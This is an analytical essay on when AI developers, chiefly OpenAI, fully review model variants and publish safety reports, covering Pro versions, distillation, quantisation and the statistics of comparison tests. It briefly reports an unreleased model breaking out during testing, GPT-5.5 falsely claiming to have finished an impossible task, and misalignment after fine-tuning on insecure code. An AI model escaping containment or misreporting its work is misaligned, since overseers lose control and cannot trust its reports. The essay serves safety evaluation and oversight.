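There is a reasonable argument for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Tests for severe risks measure whether a model gives people dangerous abilities that they could not already get, and OpenAI released the stronger o3, with a system card, two days later. Someone looking for help with a weapon would probably have gained little from GPT-4.1 once o3 was available. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, wrote that it added no new modalities (kinds of input or output), did not surpass o3 in intelligence, and did as well as the older GPT-4o on OpenAI's standard safety tests.

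Critics replied that system cards do more than warn about new dangers. Adler described them as the industry's main tool for telling the public what safety testing a company has done. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that the improvements in GPT-4.1, which OpenAI itself had advertised, made a report more important. GPT-4.1 solved about 55% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

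Outside tests soon found problems with GPT-4.1 that were unrelated to weapons. SplxAI, a company that red-teams AI systems, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and reported that GPT-4.1 went off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. A system card would normally cover such behaviour, but it would not trigger a full review if severe capabilities were the only criterion.

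The claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is also hard to check. The model was released on 14 April, the day before the date on version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied. In that version, OpenAI promised to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show whether GPT-4.1 met that condition.

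OpenAI's argument justifies running fewer dangerous-capability tests on GPT-4.1, but not launching it without a published safety report. Heidecke's comparison with GPT-4o would have fit in a short addendum like the one OpenAI later published for GPT-5.1.

### What the voluntary commitments cover

Companies' promises to governments do not determine which releases get a full review. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would test models before release and publish reports on all new significant releases within scope. The scope was generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2.

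The scope of the commitments depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, they cover most of the main models that these companies have released since 2024, including GPT-4.1. If it means the time of each release, they cover only models more capable than any already on the market, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than a rival's without having promised anything about it. The second reading fits the ordinary meaning of "current", but it makes the promise much narrower than the public might have assumed.

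Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments cover general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Signatories promised to assess the risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.

The Seoul wording is broader in two ways. It includes models that only equal the best, and the word "systems" brings in products that share a model's weights but do more with them. On a natural reading, the Seoul commitments cover GPT-5.4 Pro, even if it was only the Thinking model with more computing power, but not most mini versions. For the systems they cover, they require a risk assessment and some public transparency, but not a separate card for every release.

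### How small steps escape a trigger

Suppose a developer fully reviews a model that scores 60 on a dangerous-capability test. Its rule requires another full review when a release scores at least 5 points more than its predecessor. The developer then makes five releases, each scoring 4 points more than the last. None of them requires a full review, even though the fifth scores 80, which is 20 points more than the model the developer reviewed.

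The remedy is to compare each release with the last fully reviewed model.

| Release | Score | Gain over predecessor | Gain over last fully reviewed model | Full review under the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 68 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 72 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 76 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | 80 | 4 | 4 | No |

The developer now carries out two more full reviews. With a trigger of *d* points, the old rule allows scores to rise by almost *n* × *d* points over *n* releases without a full review. Under the new rule, every release that skips a full review scores less than *d* points above a model that had one.

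Anthropic's 2024 policy compared each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. OpenAI's six-month check similarly looks for material changes since the last update to the report. But the Preparedness Framework does not specify what OpenAI should compare an "incremental update" with, so a reviewer should ask for the name and date of the baseline.

The better rule also needs reliable measurements. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets about 70% right has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points if the errors are independent, so a 5-point trigger would often go off by chance or miss a real difference. Reducing that standard error to 1 point would take about 4,200 questions. Some of the most informative tests are far too small for this. In the 15-scenario cyber range that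 OpenAI used for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one more success raises the score by almost 7 points.

Giving the new model and the reviewed one the same questions several times reduces the noise in the comparison. The developer also has to keep the reviewed snapshot available to rerun it whenever the tests change. If a test is too small for a rule based on the difference in points, it is better for experts to look at which tasks the new model can do that the reviewed one could not.

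### Models that only the developer uses

Most of these triggers depend on a release, but employees may use a model for months before then, and a developer may never release it. The Preparedness Framework covers some of these cases. It applies to significant internal agents that extend the frontier, and OpenAI can apply it to an unfinished model if the company forecasts a severe risk. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

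High capability in cybersecurity requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. High capability in biology or AI self-improvement does not trigger this requirement, though it does require tighter security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of version 2, welcomes the attention to internal use but objects to this gap. The objection seems strongest for self-improvement, since a model that speeds up AI research does much of its work inside the company.

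OpenAI's newer framework is more limited here. It covers models OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also requires a review before large-scale internal deployment if a model reaches certain levels of ability in AI research.

If a developer fully reviews only the models it expects to be dangerous, it will miss any whose danger it underestimates. The Hugging Face incident exposed this weakness. The OpenAI model that broke out during testing was unreleased, and OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on it. Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

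OpenAI has since tightened its rules and now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models "at Sol capability and above". The monitoring checks every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and requires roughly 20% extra computing. Using a named model as the threshold is practical because staff can compare a new model with one they already know, but they still need to test the new model early enough to tell whether it meets the threshold.

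By November, OpenAI was also monitoring every internal deployment that used tools. This rule and the safety review that now comes before internal use depend on how people use a model, so they apply even to models nobody expects to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on the framework that would make this a rule.

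Others have also called for earlier reviews. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring companies to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The law would let regulators block either step.

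Outsiders have little chance of checking whether a developer follows its internal triggers, because there is no public launch to compare with the date of a review. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine how a company monitors its internal agents and what it permits them to do. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months.

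## Deciding whether one model's test results can stand for another's

A developer that does not fully review a variant usually relies on tests it has already run on a related model. A result used as evidence about a second model is a proxy result. If OpenAI measures how well GPT-5.5 troubleshoots laboratory work and applies the score to GPT-5.5 Pro, the score is a direct result for GPT-5.5 and a proxy result for GPT-5.5 Pro. Proxy results save a lot of work, and some are almost as good as a new test, but others do not show the difference between the models that a reviewer needs to know about.

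### OpenAI's Pro versions

OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025. Johnivan (2025), in *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’*, reported that it beat earlier models on benchmarks for maths, science and coding. OpenAI wrote in its notice that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and referred readers to the o3 system card for safety information. In that card, OpenAI had placed o3 below the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Those findings hold for o3-pro only if its extra computing does not raise it to the High threshold in any of these areas, and OpenAI gave no evidence on this in its notice.

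Two months later, OpenAI explained its reasoning better. It called the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro and did not repeat most of the tests. It did repeat the biological tests on the Pro setting, because parallel test-time compute can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold in biology.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card or a published explanation. It may have applied its GPT-5 rule privately, and for GPT-5.4 Pro the rule would have required less than before. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a strong result could not have moved Pro up to High. Separate tests would mainly have shown how far Pro was from Critical, the next level up.

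With GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026, OpenAI went back to explaining its approach and published some separate results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | Below the 80% expert baseline | 81.67% |
| Biochemistry knowledge | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Real weaknesses in web applications | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |
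| Professional hacking puzzles | Too high for the test to be useful | Not run |
| Cyber range | 14 of 15 scenarios | No result listed |

Pro passed the expert baseline on the laboratory questions, but the standard model did not. The margin was small, and the result did not change GPT-5.5's biology classification, which was already High. But anyone who had used the standard model's score for Pro would have wrongly concluded that Pro did not pass the baseline.

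The biochemistry result is more awkward because OpenAI's threshold can be read in two ways. OpenAI had decided in advance that a 30% jump between models would call for further investigation, and it measured the jump in percentage points. GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Pro gained 8.29. Both are far below 30, but GPT-5.4 Thinking scored only 30.97%, so a model would have to nearly double that score to trigger the rule. As a proportion of GPT-5.4 Thinking's score, the gains are about 4% and 27%, which puts Pro close to the threshold. A developer that sets a rule like this should state whether it means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier model's score.

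OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to its Pro and Enterprise customers in July 2026. In the card for the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI classifies Sol, Terra and Luna, and it is unclear whether the company tested Sol Pro separately. The same launch introduced "ultra", a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI published one cybersecurity score for ultra in the launch announcement, in a long table of product benchmarks. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can write proof-of-concept attacks on complex software, ultra scored 74.3%, a modest gain over ordinary Sol's 71.2%.

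OpenAI released the fast version of GPT-5.5 with its own report, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), 12 days after the GPT-5.5 card. The fast version was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and cybersecurity. The most powerful version, by contrast, relied largely on another model's results. Whether OpenAI reuses results seems to depend much more on whether it regards a release as a separate model than on how capable the release is.

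### The accidental benchmark run

The 2026 dispute over Pro versions began with the mistaken $6,000 run described earlier. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* describes how Mahajan and a co-author meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6, which was helping them, ran Pro instead. On Fig-QA, the benchmark's section on reading scientific figures, Pro without tools did about as well as Opus 4.6 with tools, at around 78%. Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro, so they concluded that the best available model for some dual-use biology tasks had probably been on sale for two months without published safety tests.

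The finding has serious limits. Mahajan and the co-author report a large gain but give no score for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the comparison that matters for a proxy result. The figure they give compares two companies' models under different conditions, with no margin of error. Skill at reading charts is also weak evidence that a model could help make a pathogen. They predicted from general benchmarks that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model at virology, but they had not run the virology test. They also thought it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters covered it too.

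In their correction, they also acknowledged that others had raised the issue before, and in the comments they agreed that "system" would be a better word than "model". They still wanted a small outside team to test new releases quickly. They argued that OpenAI clearly considers Pro more capable, since it charges much more for Pro, lists it separately and markets it as the strongest option.

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.5 Pro are better evidence than the accidental run because the company reported results for both Pro and the standard model on the same test. The difference was in the same direction as in the accidental run, with Pro scoring about 7 points higher than GPT-5.5 in biochemistry.

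### Same weights, different system

OpenAI's defenders reply that Pro adds scaffolding (software that runs a model and handles its outputs) to weights the company has already tested. An attacker could imitate Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. A tester could use this imitation to estimate how much Pro adds, though it would be imperfect because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning from API customers.

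Miles Brundage objected to this, saying that a system card is about more than the model. He also warned that lax processes become more dangerous every day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wanted to see o3-pro's own scores in the charts, since they would presumably differ from o3's.

I find that both sides are right about different tests.

OpenAI counts a cyber-range scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, so the standard model's score already reflects much of what repeated attempts can do. To check for Critical capability, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 attack browsers and other well-defended software in campaigns lasting several days, pursuing many lines of attack in parallel. The model found promising faults but never produced a complete working attack, so the standard model's results are good evidence about Pro for that threshold.

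A test that gives a model one chance to answer is much weaker evidence about a system that makes many attempts. OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound for the standard model, so they cannot also be an upper limit for Pro. The reply that the two models share the same weights is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's tests allow many attempts, and weaker where a score rests on one answer.

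### What repeated attempts can add

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A system that runs the model 16 times could therefore usually succeed.

The 81% figure is the highest success rate a system could reach by choosing among its attempts, because it assumes the system always recognises a success. If the system chose at random, it would succeed only 10% of the time. If it picked out a successful attempt in three quarters of the cases where there was one, it would reach about 61%. Recognising success is often easy in cybersecurity, where an attack on a test machine either works or doesn't. It is much harder in biology, where testing a protocol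 can take weeks of lab work. A system that combines parts of several answers could exceed 81%, because it might succeed even when every individual attempt had failed.

Real attempts also help less than the formula suggests. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.5 a set of expert-level cyber tasks, and OpenAI reports the results for one attempt and for the best of five.

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in five | Formula's prediction for five |
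|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 90.5% | 99.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% however often it tries. The correct method is to apply the formula to each task separately and average the results, which requires several attempts at every task.

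Small samples are another problem. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The example above uses that 10% rate, but one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. For 16 attempts, the ceiling could then be as low as 4% or close to 100%. A reviewer would need more runs before applying this result to a system that makes many attempts.

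Repeated attempts can also weaken refusals. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts complies, and a selector that ranks helpful answers higher might choose that one. A selector that ranks cautious answers higher would have the opposite effect. The standard model's refusal rate doesn't show whether a Pro version refuses more or less often, so the Pro version's refusals need to be tested separately.

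### When the weights or settings change

A Pro version doesn't change the model's weights, but fine-tuning and other further training do, sometimes only slightly. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* describes a near-final version of the model and the version launched after a small amount of additional training. OpenAI reused the near-final version's results for red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and ran every other test on the launched version. This was reasonable because tests with people are slow and expensive, and the tests run on the launched version had a good chance of exposing any large change.

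SecureBio was more cautious with GPT-5.5. It tested two pre-release versions, noted that they differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences.

Larger training changes can greatly alter one behaviour without altering related ones. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI, the model claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo saw no deceptive actions in its other tests of covert behaviour. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as a new model and did not propose to reuse GPT-5.4's results for it, but a reviewer who had checked only an average, or only the other tasks, would have missed the fourfold increase from GPT-5.4.

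The effects of deliberate fine-tuning are even harder to predict. In Owain Evans's work on insecure code, described earlier, GPT-4.1 became misaligned more often than GPT-4o after similar fine-tuning. A model's behavior before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model should test some fine-tuned copies, including ones trained on bad data.

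For distilled and smaller models, the question is instead whether the flagship's results can serve as an upper limit. The GPT-5.6 family is a useful test, whether or not OpenAI distilled Terra and Luna from Sol. The first four rows below come from OpenAI's launch announcement and the last from its preview card.

| Test | Sol (flagship) | Terra | Luna (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, progress towards a working browser exploit | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% |
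| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% |
| Debugging OpenAI's research experiments | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% |
| NanoGPT, an AI research task | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Resisting prompt injection in search and function calls | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |

Terra scores about 20 points below Sol on ExploitBench, almost as high on debugging, and higher on NanoGPT. Sol's cyber scores would therefore be a safe but very loose upper limit for Terra's, while its AI research scores would not be a safe limit. Terra also resists prompt injection better than Sol, so which model does better depends on the test.

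Distillation carries a further risk. If a small model's training text contains many of the larger model's expert answers and few of its refusals, the small model could gain the ability without learning to refuse. The protections around a small model may also differ. At the preview, OpenAI ran new classifiers on Sol and Terra that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer midway, but it did not list them for Luna. A reviewer would learn little about Luna from a red-teaming result for Sol with those classifiers switched on.

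Quantisation should usually change a model less than fine-tuning does, because it rounds the existing weights instead of training the model further. A weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values, while one stored in four bits can take only 16. This rounding can still make the model answer a borderline request it used to refuse, or refuse one it used to answer. If these changes cancel out, the average refusal rate will stay the same even though the model has started answering some harmful requests. Developers can catch this by running the safety prompts on the compressed version that customers will use and comparing its answers with the original model's one by one.

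Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, can change test results substantially even when the weights stay the same. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn real weaknesses into working attacks, OpenAI reports that Sol succeeded 24.9% of the time with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours. A reviewer who saw only the first figure would underestimate what the same model could do for a user who gave it more time.

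For the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest effort setting, because most people use the model that way, and its capability tests at the highest. The highest setting is clearly right for capability tests, since they are meant to find the upper limit. Using only the lowest setting for safety tests is harder to defend. Subscribers could choose their effort level with a slider, and a refusal rate measured at the lowest setting is only a proxy for the rate at the others. More reasoning may well make a model better at applying safety rules, but it could also lead the model to justify an answer it should refuse. Running a few hundred of the same prompts at the lowest, default and highest settings would measure how much refusal rates change with effort.

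### Designing a comparison test

A comparison test is a smaller set of tests that a developer runs on both the reviewed model and the variant, to see whether the first model's results still hold. The developer should choose the tests based on how the variant differs. If the variant makes extra attempts, the developer should test refusals and any capability near a threshold. If the variant is compressed, the developer mostly needs to repeat the refusal prompts. A test that the reviewed model has already mastered cannot show improvement, which is why OpenAI did not run its hacking puzzles on GPT-5.5 Pro. In that case the developer needs a harder test, because skipping the old one does not show whether the variant is more capable.

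The simplest calculation applies when the variant passes everything. If it produces no harmful answers to *n* independent prompts, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that solves:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The limit *p* is approximately 3/*n* for *n* prompts, or about 1% for 300. A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore compatible with one failure in every hundred similar requests, or 10,000 in a million. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

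The prompts must be independent. If a tester writes 30 requests and rewords each of them ten times, the model may respond to all ten versions the same way. In the worst case, the 300 prompts count as only 30, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%.

Comparing two models takes more data than checking one. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of prompts that each model needs is:

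*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally safe. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Reviewed model's failure rate | Variant's failure rate | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
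| 0.05% | 0.07% | 235,000 |

With only 300 prompts per model, the test would detect a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 4% about 30% of the time. The rest of the time, a developer could truthfully report no statistically significant difference even though the rate had doubled.

OpenAI's August card has scores of 0.906, 0.925 and 0.943 for avoiding extremist content, which match 48, 49 and 50 acceptable answers out of 53, so the test may have as few as 53 prompts. In the GPT-5.5 card, the score in the same category fell from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.925 for GPT-5.5. If that test was the same size, GPT-5.5 failed four times and GPT-5.4 Thinking never did. OpenAI describes most of the declines in that table as not statistically significant, and a difference of four failures in 53 would not be significant. But a test that small could not rule out a real decline.

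It is better to require evidence that the variant is safe enough. The developer first chooses the largest increase in failures it would accept, then lets one model's results stand for the other's only if the data rule out a larger increase. If both models really fail 2% of the time and the developer will accept an increase of up to 2 percentage points, about 600 prompts per model give an 80% chance of passing, with a 5% risk of passing a variant that is exactly 2 points worse. Too little data then counts against reusing the results, as it should. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lets the company leave a safety report unchanged when a model is "similarly safe or safer", a claim that needs this kind of test to support it.

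Giving both models the same prompts makes it easier to detect a difference between them. Suppose the reviewed model fails on 8 of 400 prompts and the variant on 16. If the results are treated as two separate samples, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 10% of the time, so most analysts would not call it significant. Now suppose both models failed on seven of the same prompts. That leaves one prompt that only the reviewed model failed and nine that only the variant failed. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

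Rare failures need a different approach because few developers could write 235,000 good prompts by hand. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to count the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. It then compared the results with the same simulation for GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI found no other significant change and judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially alter the model's risk.

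This is a real comparison test, and a good one for ordinary use, but OpenAI ran it only on Sol, so the results don't show how Terra or Luna would behave. Because the test replaces only the last reply, it also misses any harm that builds up as a new model steers a conversation over many turns.

OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for multiple comparisons. With ten independent categories, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 65%. This approach would be careless in a research paper, but it suits a first check for safety problems, because letting a problem reach users is worse than doing some extra testing after a false alarm.

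Someone should read the failed answers before deciding what a difference in scores means. GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking on hateful content, scoring 0.868 compared with 0.943. OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Reading the answers can also reveal the opposite mistake, where a grader passed an answer it should have failed.

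Two sound tests can also give conflicting results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable results rose from 3.3% for the model that ChatGPT had been using to 9.9% for the August version of Sol, which OpenAI called a significant decline in performance. Its trials with real users showed no increase. Both results could be correct, because the simulation uses difficult conversations that are rare in ordinary use, and a trial might include too few of them to show a change. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy. The test exists to protect the people in those rare conversations, and self-harm is serious enough that the simulated result should have carried more weight than the average from the trials.

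## Comparing how thoroughly different models are reviewed

Recording only whether a model has a system card can hide large differences between reviews. Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.5 both have cards. For Grok 4.1, xAI published results from two cybersecurity benchmarks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published results from hacking puzzles, a web benchmark, a cyber range and a long search for faults in well-defended software, along with findings from three outside organisations.

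### A checklist for depth

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Risk areas | Each severe risk the developer tested for, and the tests it used |
| Safeguards | Results with the protections on, and results for a version that does not refuse |
| Effort | Attempts per task, tools, thinking time and any fine-tuning |
| Outside testers | Who they were, what access they had, who paid them and who controlled publication |
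| Time | Days of access, and days between the last result and the release |
| Snapshot | The exact version tested and the exact version released |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has enough detail to fill in much of this checklist for the main developers' flagship models. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. This edition of the index, dated July, uses evidence up to 3 June. The risk areas counted below are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, automated AI research, misalignment, and manipulation.

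| Model | Risk areas with results | Tests without safeguards | Outside testers before release | Longest outside access | Final tests on the released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 5 | Yes | UK AI Security Institute | Not specified | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 5 | Yes, by outside testers | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, US and UK government institutes | 2 to 3 weeks | Yes |
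| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 of 5 | Yes, by outside testers | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | 2 to 3 weeks | No, but Google described its later changes |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 4 of 5 | Yes | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | Not specified | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 | 4 of 5 | Yes | None named | Not specified | Not specified |

Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.5 both score 4 of 5 for risk areas, despite the gap between their cybersecurity tests. Listing the tests is therefore better than counting the areas.

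A "yes" in the last column can also mean very little. According to the index, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through final safety tests. But Z.ai published no details of those tests, so outsiders can't tell what the released version passed.

Effort is the hardest item to judge from outside, because the setting that uses the most compute is not always the most capable. Google ran its cybersecurity tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer. The model did significantly worse with Deep Think on. Without it, the model reached Google's alert threshold, an early warning that it may be close to a dangerous level of capability. For the other four risk areas, the index lists only Deep Think results. Google may have had good reasons for this, but the cybersecurity result suggests that developers should at least try both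 modes before deciding which shows a model's full ability.

### What the main studies measured

Four studies are especially useful for comparing how thoroughly models are reviewed. All rely heavily on what developers choose to publish, and only one includes new tests of models.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven independent experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, six of which concern risk assessment. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The institute aims to grade what companies have actually done, but its evidence comes from public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, and it has to assume that companies' reports are true. An F may mean that a company ran no tests or that it kept them private.

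Grades can also change because a company documents its testing in more detail. In the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, Meta's entry for Llama 4 recorded a claim that experts had tested for weapons risks but did not describe the method. For Muse Spark, Meta described its tests, the model versions it used and the tools it gave those models. Meta's testing may well have improved too, but comparing the two editions cannot show by how much.

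*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for describing chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a report should state, for example, how many questions a test had, which model version was tested and how human experts scored. Two analysts assessed most of the tests separately, then resolved their differences with the third author and invited the companies to object.

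Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report and seven by none. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what evidence would overturn its conclusions. Detail also varied within a single report. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 for another.

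The format of a benchmark can change how two models compare. On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, using a format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, asked both models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden o3's improvement. A reviewer who finds the same test in a flagship's card and a mini version's card should check that the format was also the same.

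Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, covered a much larger set of models and a different group of harms. They scored 186 reports that developers published at release and 183 later sources, of which 152 came entirely from outsiders, on seven topics including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators. A score of 0 meant no reported evaluation, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the test.

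Developers' release reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They searched for outside work on each topic, so they mostly found studies that covered it, while a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. The comparison is better evidence that developers report little than that outside evaluators are nearly four times as thorough.

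This study also compares releases by the same developer. Meta scored 3 for bias on OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only 1 on Llama 4. Google's Flan-T5-XXL scored 3 for bias, sensitive content and uneven performance across groups, while the smaller Flan-T5-XL, also from October 2022, scored 0 on all three. A coverage check should look for differences like this, though this one shows only that Google reported less about the smaller model.

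In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. The team reviewed what six developers had reported about seven models and systems, then tested four models themselves. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests to see how often each model complied.

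| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The two OpenAI models had similar knowledge but refused at very different rates, so they would look equally risky to someone who saw only the first column. The second column doesn't show that o1 knew much more chemistry than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so even the first column comes from the finished products. They chose their risk thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, purely for illustration. In their July 2025 post, they also complained that OpenAI had yet to publish a card for o3, but OpenAI had published it three months earlier.

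| Study | Testing or reporting? | Which models does it compare? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Mostly reporting, with some survey answers about testing | One flagship from each developer |
| Reed and colleagues | Reporting | One model report from each developer |
| Reuel and colleagues | Reporting | Different developers, and one developer's releases over time |
| Bowen and colleagues | Reporting, plus a small test of released models | Mostly different developers, but two of the tested models are OpenAI's |

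None of these studies measures whether a developer reviews its smaller models as thoroughly as its flagships. To find out, a reviewer has to fill in the checklist for each pair.

### Applying the checklist to GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 mini

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini 12 days after GPT-5.4 Thinking and added its results to the same card.

| Item | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
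| Risk areas | Biology, and cybersecurity with three kinds of test | Biology, and cybersecurity with two kinds of test |
| Safeguards | Safety Advisory Group found the cyber safeguards sufficient | OpenAI also scored the biology tests with refusals counted as correct |
| Effort | 16 attempts at each cyber-range scenario | No cyber-range result |
| Outside testers | Irregular and Apollo Research | Not established |
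| Time | Not established | Not established |
| Snapshot | Outside testers had a near-final version | Not established |

Counting refusals as correct answers is an easy substitute for testing a version of the model that does not refuse. On a quiz, this errs on the side of caution, because the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. But it cannot show how far the model would get through a long task if it did not refuse.

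The missing cyber-range result is the more serious gap. In the GPT-5 family, the mini reasoning model did better on the range than the larger one, so OpenAI had the most reason on this test to doubt that a smaller model would be weaker. On the published evidence, GPT-5.4 mini's cybersecurity review was shallower, and the model's size alone is a poor reason for that.

### Why some reviews are deeper

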